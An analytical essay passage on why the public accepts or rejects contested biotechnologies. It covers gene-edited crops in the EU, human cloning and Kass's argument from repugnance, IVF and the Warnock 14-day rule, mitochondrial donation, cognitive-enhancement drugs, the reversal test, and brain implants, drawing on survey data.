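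The newest dispute is over what the EU calls new genomic techniques, chiefly gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the existing law on modified organisms. Wageningen University & Research's *Researchers propose new framework for regulating engineered crops* (2022) explains that by 2022 the EU was regulating every variety made with the editing tool CRISPR, while other governments looked at the size of the genetic change and the source of any added material. France went further. According to *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, it treated some herbicide-tolerant plants as genetically engineered although breeders had produced them by random mutation, a method regulators have long considered traditional.

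The European Commission proposed looser rules for gene-edited plants in 2023, and in December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal. It would exempt plants from most of the law on modified organisms if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Seed for these plants would carry a label, but food made from them would not. Other edited plants would stay under the stricter rules. The Parliament and the member states still had to formally adopt the deal, and the Commission's proposal allowed two more years before the new rules would apply, so the older law still covers gene-edited crops in 2026.

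The negotiators excluded plants edited to tolerate herbicides from the exemption. Editing a plant for this purpose is no less natural than editing it to survive drought, so disgust and perceived unnaturalness do not explain the exclusion. However, herbicide tolerance is the trait that campaigners most associate with pesticide use and with the companies that sell both the seed and the spray.

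## Human cloning and in vitro fertilisation

Opponents of GM food often accuse scientists of playing God, and critics made the same charge against two ways of creating human embryos in a laboratory, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and cloning. The public came to accept IVF but not cloning. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in a womb. The first IVF child was born in 1978, and the procedure is now routine. Cloning would produce a child who is a genetic copy of one existing person. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, and most Americans still consider it wrong.

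### Dolly and the bans on human cloning

In February 1997 Ian Wilmut and colleagues in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had removed the nucleus from a sheep's unfertilised egg and replaced it with the nucleus of an udder cell from another ewe. The nucleus contains nearly all of a cell's DNA, so the lamb was genetically almost identical to that ewe. The team transferred 277 nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one live lamb.

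People reacted immediately to the prospect that the same technique might work in humans. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) lists "grotesque", "revolting" and "repulsive" among the words he heard most often. Wilmut himself said he would find cloning a human being offensive. President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning research, although the government was not funding any, and gave a national bioethics commission ninety days to report. In June the commission called any attempt to clone a person morally unacceptable "at this time" and recommended a legal ban for three to five years.

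Dozens of countries, including Britain in 2001, went on to ban the cloning of people. The United States has no federal ban. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted cloned babies, but members disagreed over whether to ban cloning embryos for medical research as well, and two bills that passed the House of Representatives failed in the Senate. The same disagreement prevented a United Nations treaty. The General Assembly instead adopted the non-binding *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain and several other opponents already banned reproductive cloning and objected only because the declaration could also cover research, so governments agreed about cloned babies more widely than the vote suggests.

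Gallup has asked Americans almost every year since 2001 whether they find cloning morally acceptable.

| Year | Cloning humans is acceptable | Cloning animals is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% | 31% |
| 2010 | 9% | 31% |
| 2018 | 16% | 40% |
| 2023 | 12% | 34% |
| 2025 | 8% | 34% |
| 2026 | 9% | 27% |

Acceptance of human cloning roughly doubled by 2018 and then fell most of the way back. In 2026, 86% of Americans called it morally wrong, compared with 88% in 2001. Acceptance of animal cloning was also at its lowest in the series in 2026, but so was acceptance of birth control, gambling and the death penalty in Gallup's polling, so Americans may have become stricter about many things.

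Public support for cloning depended on its purpose. In Gallup polling, 59% favoured cloning human organs or body parts for transplants and 51% favoured cloning adult cells for medical research. Support was lower for cloning embryos for research (34%), cloning pets (15%) and cloning intended to produce a baby (8%). Some respondents may not have realised that growing a cloned organ could involve an embryo, but the word "cloning" alone clearly did not put most respondents off.

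In January 2003, 86% of Gallup respondents said that cloning intended to result in a human birth should be illegal. Gallup did not ask whether they would still say so if cloning were safe and useful, so the series cannot show how much of the opposition does not depend on cloning's consequences.

### Kass's argument from repugnance

Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Chicago, first published his essay in *The New Republic* in June 1997, a few months after the news about Dolly. He admits that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. His case for trusting revulsion about cloning can be set out in five steps:

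1. The prospect of cloning a human being repels people of nearly every kind, including atheists and scientists.
2. Some acts, such as father-daughter incest and mutilating a corpse, are terribly wrong even though nobody can fully explain why, and people are right to trust their revulsion at them.
3. Cloning repels people for the same sort of reason. They sense a violation of something they rightly value, and are not just reacting to its novelty.
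4. Widespread revulsion is therefore prima facie evidence that cloning is wrong, meaning evidence that stands until somebody rebuts it. The burden of argument falls on those who would allow cloning.
5. The defenders of cloning have not met that burden, so the law should forbid it.

The most plausible reading of Kass's argument is that people's repugnance may be a response to a wrong they can't yet articulate. People know many things that they can't explain. May (2016), in *Repugnance as Performance Error*, rejects Kass's conclusion but offers a helpful comparison from the linguist Noam Chomsky. English speakers can tell that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, though few could state the rules behind it. Moral knowledge might sometimes work in the same way.

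Kass also tries to explain part of why he thinks cloning is wrong. His first objection is that an attempt to clone a person would be a dangerous experiment on a child who could not consent. Even a healthy clone, he argues, would be the much younger twin of a parent, and people would always compare the child with the original. Parents would have selected the child's entire genetic make-up, which Kass considers closer to manufacturing a child than to having one. He also expects these parents to be controlling, since anyone who cloned a basketball star would hope for the child to become one too.

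Defenders of cloning reply that genes do not determine who a person becomes. Kass reasonably asks why, in that case, they insist that nobody should be cloned without consent. But people can object to others using their genes without permission even if they don't believe their genes define them, just as they can object to a stranger publishing their diary. Kass's worry about parents' expectations is harder to dismiss, although, as he concedes, many parents already try to live through their children.

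The appeal to repugnance adds little if these reasons already justify a ban. It matters most if they don't, because the case for a ban then depends on it.

### Whether repugnance is evidence

In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004) disputes the argument's second step. She points out that nearly all of Kass's examples, which also include rape and murder, have a victim who has not consented, so nobody needs disgust to see what is wrong with them. The only real exception is the mutilated corpse, and there she would rather look for reasons than assume that disgust contains wisdom.

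Nussbaum's main objection is that people have also felt disgust towards Jews, mixed-race couples, gay men and people with disabilities. *Mein Kampf*, for example, compares a Jew to a maggot in a rotting body. She thinks people are uneasy about having animal bodies that smell and decay, and project that unease onto groups with less power. Kass must therefore either defend all of these reactions, which would be monstrous, or admit that some were mistaken and explain how to tell wise disgust from mistaken disgust, but he offers no test for this.

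People who recoil from cloning are not reacting to a despised group, as people are in Nussbaum's examples, but the first cloned children could easily become such a group. Kass describes cloning as a "pollution" of human begetting, and people who accepted that description might find it hard not to extend their feelings about the procedure to the child.

Fischer's *Disgust as Heuristic* summarises the general reply that defenders of disgust make to these objections. Anger and fear have also fed persecution and vary between cultures, so if a bad record disqualifies disgust, it should disqualify them too. Defenders add that disgust may sometimes mislead people without usually doing so. Against the comparison with anger, Nussbaum argued in *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Sanchez, that an angry person can give others reasons to share the anger, such as the murder of a child, whereas someone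 disgusted by gay men has no comparable reason to offer. She also accepted that disgust is a useful rough guide to physical danger, as when milk smells bad.

The reply does establish that a fallible intuition can be evidence. How much weight the intuition deserves depends on how often people also recoil from harmless practices. Suppose, for illustration, that people recoil from eight in ten practices that are seriously wrong. If they recoil from only two in ten harmless novelties, their revulsion makes the odds that a new practice is seriously wrong four times as high. If they recoil from eight in ten harmless novelties as well, their revulsion doesn't change the odds. Nobody has measured these rates. Kass picked examples in which revulsion was right and Nussbaum picked examples in which it was wrong, so neither list shows how often people recoil from harmless practices.

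May objects instead that disgust hardly affects moral judgement. In Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiment, participants who felt disgust gave one act an average wrongness rating of 14 out of 100, while the others gave it 2.7, so both groups thought the act was basically fine. If disgust has so little influence, people probably oppose cloning for other reasons, such as fear of harm, and their disgust is a by-product of believing that cloning is wrong, so it cannot be evidence for that belief.

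This objection is weaker than it looks, because the experiments tested only incidental disgust, not disgust at cloning itself. Kass could also drop the appeal to disgust and rely on the intuition that cloning is wrong, whatever feeling comes with it. *Reasons reflection and repugnance* replies that wise people rely on an intuition only when reflection and experience have trained it. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to get worse draws on experience with hundreds of patients, but nobody has any experience with human clones.

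Fischer proposes that disgust triggers an unconscious rule of thumb that if something is disgusting and "we wouldn't do" it, then it is wrong. The second condition would help to explain why people can stop condemning a procedure that once disgusted them. Once a couple's friends and relatives have used it, it is no longer something that "we" don't do, even if the details remain unpleasant to think about. People would then have stopped condemning the procedure because customs had changed, which is no reason to think that it had become any more or less wrong.

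### Kass's earlier opposition to IVF

Kass opposed IVF before he opposed cloning. His 1971 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service report *Genetic Engineering (1972)*, hardly relies on repugnance, so critics misread his early argument when they cite his resistance to IVF as proof that his repugnance is unreliable, as they sometimes do. Kass argued that nobody knew whether IVF would produce deformed or intellectually disabled children, and that laboratory tests on the embryo could not settle the question. In his view, doctors may try a risky treatment on a sick child for the child's own sake, but IVF could not be a treatment for a child who would not exist without it. Parents would be imposing an unknown danger on someone else to satisfy their own wish for a baby.

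He therefore asked doctors to stop trying to produce IVF babies until they could show that the method was safe, which to him meant at least regular success in monkeys. Nobody met that condition before the first human birth, as the first IVF monkeys were not born until the 1980s. Patrick Steptoe and Robert Edwards, the British doctor and scientist behind the human birth, took a risk that turned out well.

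The birth of healthy children answered Kass's 1971 argument about the safety of IVF, but he had other objections. In the same paper he asked whether safety would be enough, given that IVF was a large step towards laboratory control of human reproduction. Kass (1979) recalled concluding in a longer 1972 essay that it would be foolish to acquire and use such powers. In his cloning essay he still describes IVF as the beginning of the change from begetting to making, although he says he draws the line at cloning.

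The history of IVF is therefore awkward for his method. He can say that the public got used to something regrettable, and he quotes Dostoevsky's remark that "man gets used to everything". This is consistent, but it makes his appeal to public feeling one-sided. He counts most people's revulsion at cloning as evidence of a wrong, but does not count most people's comfort with IVF as evidence that IVF is fine.

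### Opinion before and after the first IVF birth

Much of the early hostility to IVF came from experts. The Congressional Research Service observed in 1972 that the most vocal critics of new reproductive and genetic research were biomedical scientists, ethicists and philosophers, and that the public had not yet joined them in any organised way. Lantos, in *IVF, Culture Wars, and "Joy"*, recalls that the theologian Paul Ramsey objected that the children could not consent, and that James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, assumed they would have birth defects.

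There is little evidence of public opinion on IVF before 1978. A 1969 Harris poll is usually cited as finding that most Americans thought IVF was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978, apparently healthy. Less than two weeks later, Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) reports that 93% had heard about her, 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it.

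The wording of the question probably inflated support. Gallup asked whether people opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would let infertile couples have a child. This gave supporters a sympathetic reason and left out the risk to the child and the fate of spare embryos. But 53% also said they would use IVF themselves if they could not otherwise have a child, while 36% said they would not. That is surprisingly high given that only one IVF baby had been born. Either opinion had shifted very fast or most people had never been strongly opposed.

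Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reported that in 2024, 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% considered it wrong. They were more divided on destroying frozen embryos left over from IVF, which 49% considered acceptable and 43% considered wrong. That objection concerns the embryos that never become children, so there is no obvious reason why almost half a century of healthy IVF births should have settled it.

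### The Warnock report and the 14-day limit

The British government set up a committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock to decide what the law should allow. Its 1984 report recommended permitting IVF and embryo research under a licensing authority. Scientists would have to stop growing any embryo by the fourteenth day after fertilisation. At about that time the primitive streak appears, a faint line that marks the future axis of the body. After it forms, the embryo can no longer split into twins. An American government ethics board had suggested the same limit in 1979.

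Warnock's committee could not agree about the embryo's moral status, and several members dissented from its recommendations on research. Warnock thought the public wanted some barrier that scientists could not cross, and a fourteen-day limit was one that anybody could understand and an inspector could check. She did not claim that an embryo acquires rights on day fourteen. The limit hardly restricted research at the time, because nobody could yet keep a human embryo alive in a dish for that long. Laboratories came close to the limit in 2016, and in late 2024 the British regulator proposed extending it to 28 days.

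In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to prohibit embryo research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time before it could become law. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research on embryos for up to fourteen days. That year's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses clinics and laboratories. The Act also gave doctors and nurses who object to the work the right to refuse to take part.

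### Mitochondrial donation

Twenty-five years later the same system faced a stranger proposal, to use a donor's egg to keep children from inheriting faulty mitochondria. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal diseases. Doctors in Newcastle developed a procedure in which they fertilise both the mother's egg and the donor's egg with the father's sperm. They then remove the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA from the mother's egg. The child inherits well over 99% of its DNA from the parents and the rest from the donor, which is why newspapers wrote about "three-parent babies".

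Mitochondrial donation resembles cloning in the laboratory, since both procedures put new nuclear DNA into an egg whose own has been removed, but the resulting child has a genetic mother and father and is not a copy of anyone. The HFEA's public consultation in 2012 reported broad support, although more opponents than supporters filled in its questionnaire, which was open to anyone. In February 2015 the Commons approved the procedure by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. The HFEA licensed the Newcastle clinic two years later. In July 2025 the clinic's doctors reported that seven women had given birth to eight healthy children. Some of the children had low levels of the faulty mitochondrial DNA, so doctors will need to monitor them for years.

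The procedure is still prohibited in the United States. Clinics in countries without regulation now routinely sell it to foreign patients, according to a STAT investigation summarised by Emma McDonald Kennedy (2026) for the Center for Genetics and Society.

### What could have changed minds

Five things might explain why IVF won acceptance: the children were healthy, the patients were sympathetic, the public trusted a regulator, the law set a visible limit, and nobody who objected had to take part. By 2025 British mitochondrial donation had all five too, although Parliament approved it before any British child had been born through it. Because the five occurred together in both cases, it is hard to tell which mattered, but differences between countries, years and technologies give some clues.

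There is reasonable evidence that the birth of healthy children made people more accepting of IVF. Deformity was the central fear in 1971, and each healthy birth was direct evidence against it. However, no pollster asked the public the same question before and after Louise Brown's birth, so nobody can measure its effect. Healthy births are also not enough by themselves to win acceptance. Companies have cloned livestock and pets for years, but Americans accept animal cloning no more readily than they did in 2001. Many of those cloned pregnancies fail, and most people gain nothing from the ones that succeed.

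There is somewhat better evidence that sympathy for patients increased acceptance. *Looking into the Test Tube* describes a British television documentary, shown when Louise Brown was six weeks old, whose producer set out to win sympathy for infertile couples, though this does not prove that he succeeded. The Commons votes of 1985 and 1990 are more informative. The 14-day limit was on offer both times, so it cannot by itself explain why MPs changed their minds. Between the votes, scientists and families affected by inherited disease campaigned for the research, and a few days before the second vote a London team announced the first pregnancies from embryos screened for such diseases. The comparison is imperfect because fewer than half of MPs voted in 1985. In response to Gallup's questions, far more people supported cloning to supply transplants than cloning to keep pets, which also suggests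 that purpose matters.

Public acceptance of IVF evidently does not require a trusted regulator, since 82% of Americans accept it even though the United States has no equivalent of the HFEA and no national 14-day law. A regulator may matter more when legislators must decide about something new. Britain approved mitochondrial donation and the United States blocked it. But American politics is also far more divided over abortion, which might explain the difference equally well. The case for a visible limit, such as the 14-day rule, rests mostly on Warnock's judgement about what the public wanted, which is plausible but untested.

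The freedom to abstain from a technology cannot be sufficient for public acceptance, since nobody has proposed forcing people to clone themselves and about nine in ten Americans still call human cloning wrong. That freedom could still be necessary, but these two cases can't show whether it is, because IVF was voluntary too.

### The risk of choosing IVF as the example

Supporters of a controversial technology often bring up IVF. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR*, for instance, uses it to show how fears of new medical technology can fade, but adds that IVF's success has made Americans complacent about some of the ethical concerns. *Happy Birthday Louise*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against human cloning, argues that people greeted the first IVF birth with joy and wonder, and that some participants in the cloning debate have been rewriting this history. The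 1978 poll mostly supports the Center, and if a majority never opposed IVF, it is a poor example of majority revulsion fading.

A more general problem with the IVF example is that people know about IVF's early critics because IVF succeeded, which makes the critics look foolish in hindsight. Anyone who picks a technology that the public now accepts and looks back for early disgust will find only cases where the disgust faded. Human cloning drew similar objections and has stayed near the bottom of Gallup's list for 25 years, and opposition to GM food has lasted about as long. A fair estimate of how often disgust fades would have to start with a list of technologies that initially repelled people and follow all of them, including those that nobody remembers. No such study seems to exist.

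Human cloning is also weak evidence that aversion lasts. Governments banned it before any healthy cloned child was born to grateful parents, so nobody knows whether the public would have reacted to such a family as it did to Louise Brown.

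## Drugs and brain stimulation for healthy people

Many healthy people take drugs to think better. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. Students and employees with neither condition take these drugs to concentrate or stay awake. Others use transcranial direct current stimulation, which sends a weak current through the scalp. *Why is Cognitive Enhancement Deemed Unacceptable?* (Faber, Savulescu and Douglas, 2016) describes the improvement from existing drugs as modest at best, which is less than the debate suggests.

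None of this requires surgery, so a horror of operations can't explain why people object. The pill itself can't explain it either, since the same pill may treat one person and enhance another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), even the distinction between treatment and enhancement is blurry, because a vaccine strengthens a healthy body and nearly everyone considers it ordinary medicine.

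Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, reviewed 40 studies of opinion on cognitive enhancement drugs and found three common worries: medical safety, pressure to take the drugs, and fairness. Disgust was not among them, but that may be because researchers seldom asked about it.

### Repairing and enhancing with an imaginary device

Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (*Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, 2018) asked 894 people about a fictional brain stimulator called Ceremode, which could change one mental ability at a time without side effects. About half decided whether to use it on themselves, and the rest whether to use it on other people. Both groups rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to change each of sixteen abilities, both to enhance a healthy person and to repair damage after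 a brain injury. Eight of the abilities were "core" to a person's identity, such as kindness and mood, and eight were "peripheral", such as reflexes and rote memory.

People were more willing to repair than to enhance, by about 0.4 points. Scarcity may explain part of this gap, since the instructions said there were not enough devices for every use, and most people would put the injured first. Even so, the median participant in every condition agreed that using the device was morally acceptable. Republicans and Democrats did not differ reliably in willingness, but older people were less willing.

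Moral acceptability was only loosely related to willingness. A use rated one point more acceptable scored just 0.16 points higher on willingness. People considered it slightly more acceptable to use the device on themselves than on someone else, but were more willing to use it on someone else. This contrast may not be reliable, because the paper prints the moral question with the words "your" abilities both for people asked about themselves and for people asked about someone else.

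The greater willingness to treat others came from cases where the aim was repair. When the aim was to enhance a peripheral ability in a healthy person, the published coefficients imply that people favoured themselves by more than a quarter of a point. Medaglia and colleagues suggest that people want to restore an injured person's lost self but find it hard to imagine losing their own. They also suggest that people want better memory and concentration for themselves because these abilities are useful at work. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them.

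### Traits that people consider part of themselves

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies in which young, healthy people were much more reluctant to enhance traits considered fundamental to who they are than less fundamental ones. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), reflexes and rote memory ranked as the least fundamental traits, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness as the most. The reason people gave most often for their reluctance was authenticity. They worried that they would no longer be themselves.

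This reluctance depended on wording. When an advertising slogan described a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested and no longer preferred to alter less fundamental traits. People may therefore accept a change in mood or confidence if they see it as removing an obstacle to being who they already are.

Medaglia and colleagues reported no such reluctance with brain stimulation, but their overall result averaged people's choices for themselves with their choices for others. Their coefficients imply that people were slightly less willing to alter core traits than peripheral ones in themselves, and slightly more willing to do so in others. These differences, each under a fifth of a point, cancelled out in the average. Riis and colleagues asked only about people's own traits, so the two sets of results are compatible.

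### Safety, fairness and hollow achievement

For *The Ethics of "Smart Drugs"*, Scheske and Schnall (2012) asked 50 Cambridge students how wrong it would be for healthy people to take cognitive-enhancing drugs in various circumstances, on a scale from 0 ("perfectly OK") through 3 ("somewhat wrong") to 9 ("extremely wrong").

| What varied | Lower rating | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | None: 4.0 | Long-term: 7.3 |
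| Who could afford the drug | Most people: 4.3 | Very few people: 6.5 |
| Other students in the exam taking it | Most: 5.5 | None: 7.2 |
| How people took it | In tea or coffee: 4.7 | By injection: 5.6 |
| Where people bought it | Pharmacy: 4.5 | Organic food shop: 4.8 |

All these differences except the last were statistically reliable. But each student saw every version, and comparing them may have led students to answer as they thought a decent person should. In a second study, 306 students each answered only one question. Long-term side effects still raised condemnation, from 2.7 to 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 5, but the cost of the drug no longer made a reliable difference. Safety is therefore better supported as a concern than cost. It is not the only concern, since the first group gave even a drug without side effects a 4.0.

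Concerns about fairness could explain some of the remaining opposition. Faber and colleagues described a student who takes prescription "smart pills" before his exams, and analysed the answers of 94 Americans who had never used such drugs. About 59% considered the practice unacceptable and 60% considered it unfair. They were divided on whether the student's success would be a hollow achievement (46% agreed and 41% disagreed), and only a third thought he would not deserve praise.

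Judgements of unfairness accounted for 36% of the variation in how unacceptable people found the pills. Adding judgements of hollowness and undeservingness raised this to 39%, which was not a significant improvement. But the three judgements were closely related, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.78, and someone who dislikes the pills may agree with any criticism of them. Alex was also sitting an exam with a drug he had no prescription for, which makes complaints about cheating more likely. The analysis did not include safety or purity, so it shows only that fairness predicts disapproval better than hollowness does.

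People may also credit the result to the pill instead of the person. Emilian Mihailov and colleagues studied this in *How Pills Undermine Skills* (2021), describing the drugs as legal, accessible and affordable. People who opposed using them in competitions gave less credit to the winner's skill, especially if they cared a lot about fairness. When the researchers described the drugs as widespread among competitors, the fairness objection disappeared and people gave the winner's skill more credit. The pill's chemistry had not changed, so how much people credit the pill seems to depend partly on whether they think the winner broke the norms of the contest.

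Conrad, Humphries and Chatterjee (2019), in *Attitudes Toward Cognitive Enhancement*, tested how context and wording affect approval in three online surveys with 3,727 Americans in total. On a scale from −3 to 3, people were slightly positive about employees taking enhancement pills (0.37) and about neutral on students and athletes. One explanation is that a better exam result comes at another student's expense, while better work can benefit everyone. But competition at work evidently does not raise the same objection, since people were no less approving when the employee was competing with colleagues for promotions than when the employee was working towards a shared goal.

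Calling the pills "fuel" for the brain instead of "steroids" raised approval of other people's use from about −0.1 to 0.26, but had no reliable effect on whether people would take them themselves. Conrad and colleagues thought the metaphors might stand for fulfilling one's potential and avoiding effort, but stating those ideas outright did not change approval. This is some evidence against authenticity as the explanation, though "minimize effort" may have sounded like a benefit. *Bottom Up Ethics* summarises other experiments in which people preferred an enhancer that supported greater effort to one that replaced effort.

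### Whether purity and naturalness add anything

In their second study, Scheske and Schnall also found that students condemned artificial drugs more than herbal ones, and injections more than drinks. They suggest that an injection offends a sense of purity because the needle breaks the body's protective boundary. But they didn't measure disgust, and the students may instead have been judging risk, since people tend to believe that natural drugs have fewer side effects and that injections are more powerful.

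Conrad and colleagues separated naturalness from safety more effectively. Approval of other people's use averaged 0.78 for natural pills, 0.56 for drugs shown to be safe in clinical trials, and −0.34 for new drugs with poorly understood risks. Across judgements of their own and others' use, people did not reliably prefer the natural pills to the safe drugs, as they would if they were simply averse to the artificial. However, the description of the natural pills did not mention safety, and people may have taken "natural" to mean "safe".

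The best evidence that purity is a separate concern comes from Mihailov's group. People raised purity objections to recreational as well as competitive use, and the objections persisted when enhancement became normal. Some people may therefore object to the drug itself, and neither equal access nor familiarity would satisfy them. For most people, though, concerns about safety and fairness explain more of the attitudes researchers have measured. Concern about authenticity applies mainly to changes to one's own personality.

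None of these studies directly compares all four explanations. The ratings in the table can't settle the question either, because adding lasting harm is a much bigger change than replacing a pill with a needle. Coffee, a plant-based stimulant that many people drink to stay alert, is a useful comparison. Almost nobody calls it cheating, but it is also familiar, cheap, fairly safe and available to every competitor.

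### The reversal test

Some opposition may come less from these reasons than from a preference for leaving things as they are. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs.

Suppose a safe, cheap drug would improve everyone's memory by a tenth, and a critic expects the overall consequences to be bad, perhaps because people would dwell on old grudges. Bostrom and Ord's test is to consider the opposite change, a drug that makes everyone's memory a tenth worse. The critic will probably expect that to be bad too. But if a small change in either direction would do harm, human memory must already be at or very near its best level, at least compared with nearby levels. That would be a surprising coincidence, because most points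 on a scale are not better than the points around them. The critic therefore needs to explain why memory would be an exception, and without an explanation, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

The critic might reply that evolution has already produced the right balance between remembering and forgetting. Bostrom and Ord answer that our ancestors did not need to read or reason about abstract material for hours, and that evolution favours reproduction, not happiness. They designed a second version of the test for critics who instead point to the burdens or risks of change.

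In this version, a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's memory, and people take the drug to stay at their present level. Years later the poison disappears. The drug's effect is permanent, so memory will rise above the old level unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent that. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the improvement is welcome then, there is a strong case for welcoming it now.

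Status quo bias exists outside ethics. In one study, Californian electricity customers chose among combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred to keep their current combination, as did 58% of those with unreliable service. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had.

The main objection to the reversal test is that it applies only to beliefs about consequences. A person can think that a memory drug is cheating, or that it degrades its user, without claiming that human memory is already at its best level. Bostrom and Ord accept that there may be moral limits of this kind, which their test can't fully address.

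Fairness creates a further difficulty for the reversal test. If all the students in a class have equally good memories, improving or damaging one student's memory makes the class less equal. The status quo is then best for equality, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote about people of average welfare. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues more generally that critics can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they suppose. The philosopher G. A. Cohen also defended a preference for keeping valuable things because they already exist, even when something better could replace them. If he was right, some attachment to one's present character is not a bias.

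### Stated disapproval and actual use

In Conrad and colleagues' surveys, people were more accepting of enhancement by others than by themselves. Their average answer about taking the pills themselves fell between "not sure" and "probably not". But between 10% and 13% had used prescription stimulants for enhancement, and more than 40% knew someone who had.

In a survey of 119 American colleges more than twenty years ago, about 4% of students had used prescription stimulants non-medically in the previous year. Scheske and Schnall cite this survey as showing use by up to 25% of students, but that was the rate at the college with the highest use. In the Global Drug Survey, which covered fifteen countries, the share who had used drugs for enhancement in the previous year rose from 4.9% in 2015 to 13.7% in 2017. Its participants were volunteers with an unusual interest in drugs, so these percentages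 do not describe the general public.

Drug use can be considerable despite widespread disapproval, partly because the people who disapprove are often not the ones who take the drugs. *Swiss University Students’ Attitudes toward Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement* summarises research in which users worried less than non-users about side effects and about disadvantages to those who refuse the drugs. Users may have been less worried to begin with, or may have stopped worrying after trying the drugs. But when Pohl, Boelsen and Hildt (2018) interviewed 30 users and 30 non-users in Germany for *Moral Attitudes Toward Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement (PCE)*, both groups raised ethical concerns about fair competition and personal autonomy.

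Riis and colleagues found that how morally acceptable people considered an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they were willing to take it. Competition may matter more for personal use. In one of Conrad and colleagues' surveys, people in very competitive workplaces were more willing to take the pills than people in non-competitive ones, and one participant had considered a stimulant to keep up with younger colleagues. If many of those colleagues took the drug, it might seem fairer, as it did in Mihailov's experiment, but it would also become harder to refuse.

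## Brain implants for patients and for healthy people

A brain implant requires an operation, whereas a student who dislikes the effects of a smart drug can stop taking it. No company yet sells implants to healthy people who want to think faster, so people who give their views on implants for enhancement are judging an imagined product. Some patients, however, already use implants at home.

### Where implants stand in late 2026

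Surgeons have implanted deep brain stimulators in well over 100,000 people since the 1990s, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are much rarer. In November 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company had worked with more than 30 participants by the time of the announcement.

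Neuralink's surgeons place the implant in the skull, and a robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain. The device does not cure paralysis or bring back natural speech, and the FDA has not approved it for sale.

Synchron's implant reaches the brain through a blood vessel, without opening the skull. Tech Times reported in June, in *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026), that the company was preparing its own pivotal trial. In September Paradromics announced that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had spoken in real time through an implant and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, describes a stroke patient whose implant both stimulates the brain to help movement recover and lets the patient control a computer. According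 to Chu, in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, China's regulator cleared Neuracle's NEO for clinical use in March 2026, the first such approval anywhere for an invasive BCI.

All these devices serve people with serious illnesses or disabilities. Paradromics says it wants to "restore and enhance human capabilities", but its trial aims to restore communication.

Safety evidence is still limited, even for patients. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the published studies and found that they had small samples, some participants were counted in more than one study, and long-term follow-up was incomplete. Reported problems include neurological and wound complications, and when a device stops working, participants can lose an ability they had come to depend on. Tu concludes that no type of implanted BCI should be treated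 as generally safe. A healthy person therefore has a good reason to refuse a brain implant in 2026, whether or not the idea also disgusts them.

### What Americans told Pew

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans three times whether they would want an implant that improved their thinking, most recently in a survey published in March 2022.

| When Pew asked | What the implant would do | Would want it | Would not |
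|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Improve memory or mental capacity | 26% | 72% |
| March 2016 | Give a healthy person much better concentration and information processing | 32% | 66% |
| November 2021 | Let people process information far more quickly and accurately | 20% | 78% |

The surveys don't establish a trend. Interest seems to have fallen between 2016 and 2021, but the 2014 figure lies between the other two, and Pew described the implant differently each time. Across the three surveys, between a fifth and a third of Americans wanted such an implant and a clear majority did not. No national poll appears to have repeated the question since 2021, so the available figures predate January 2024, when Neuralink first put its device into a person.

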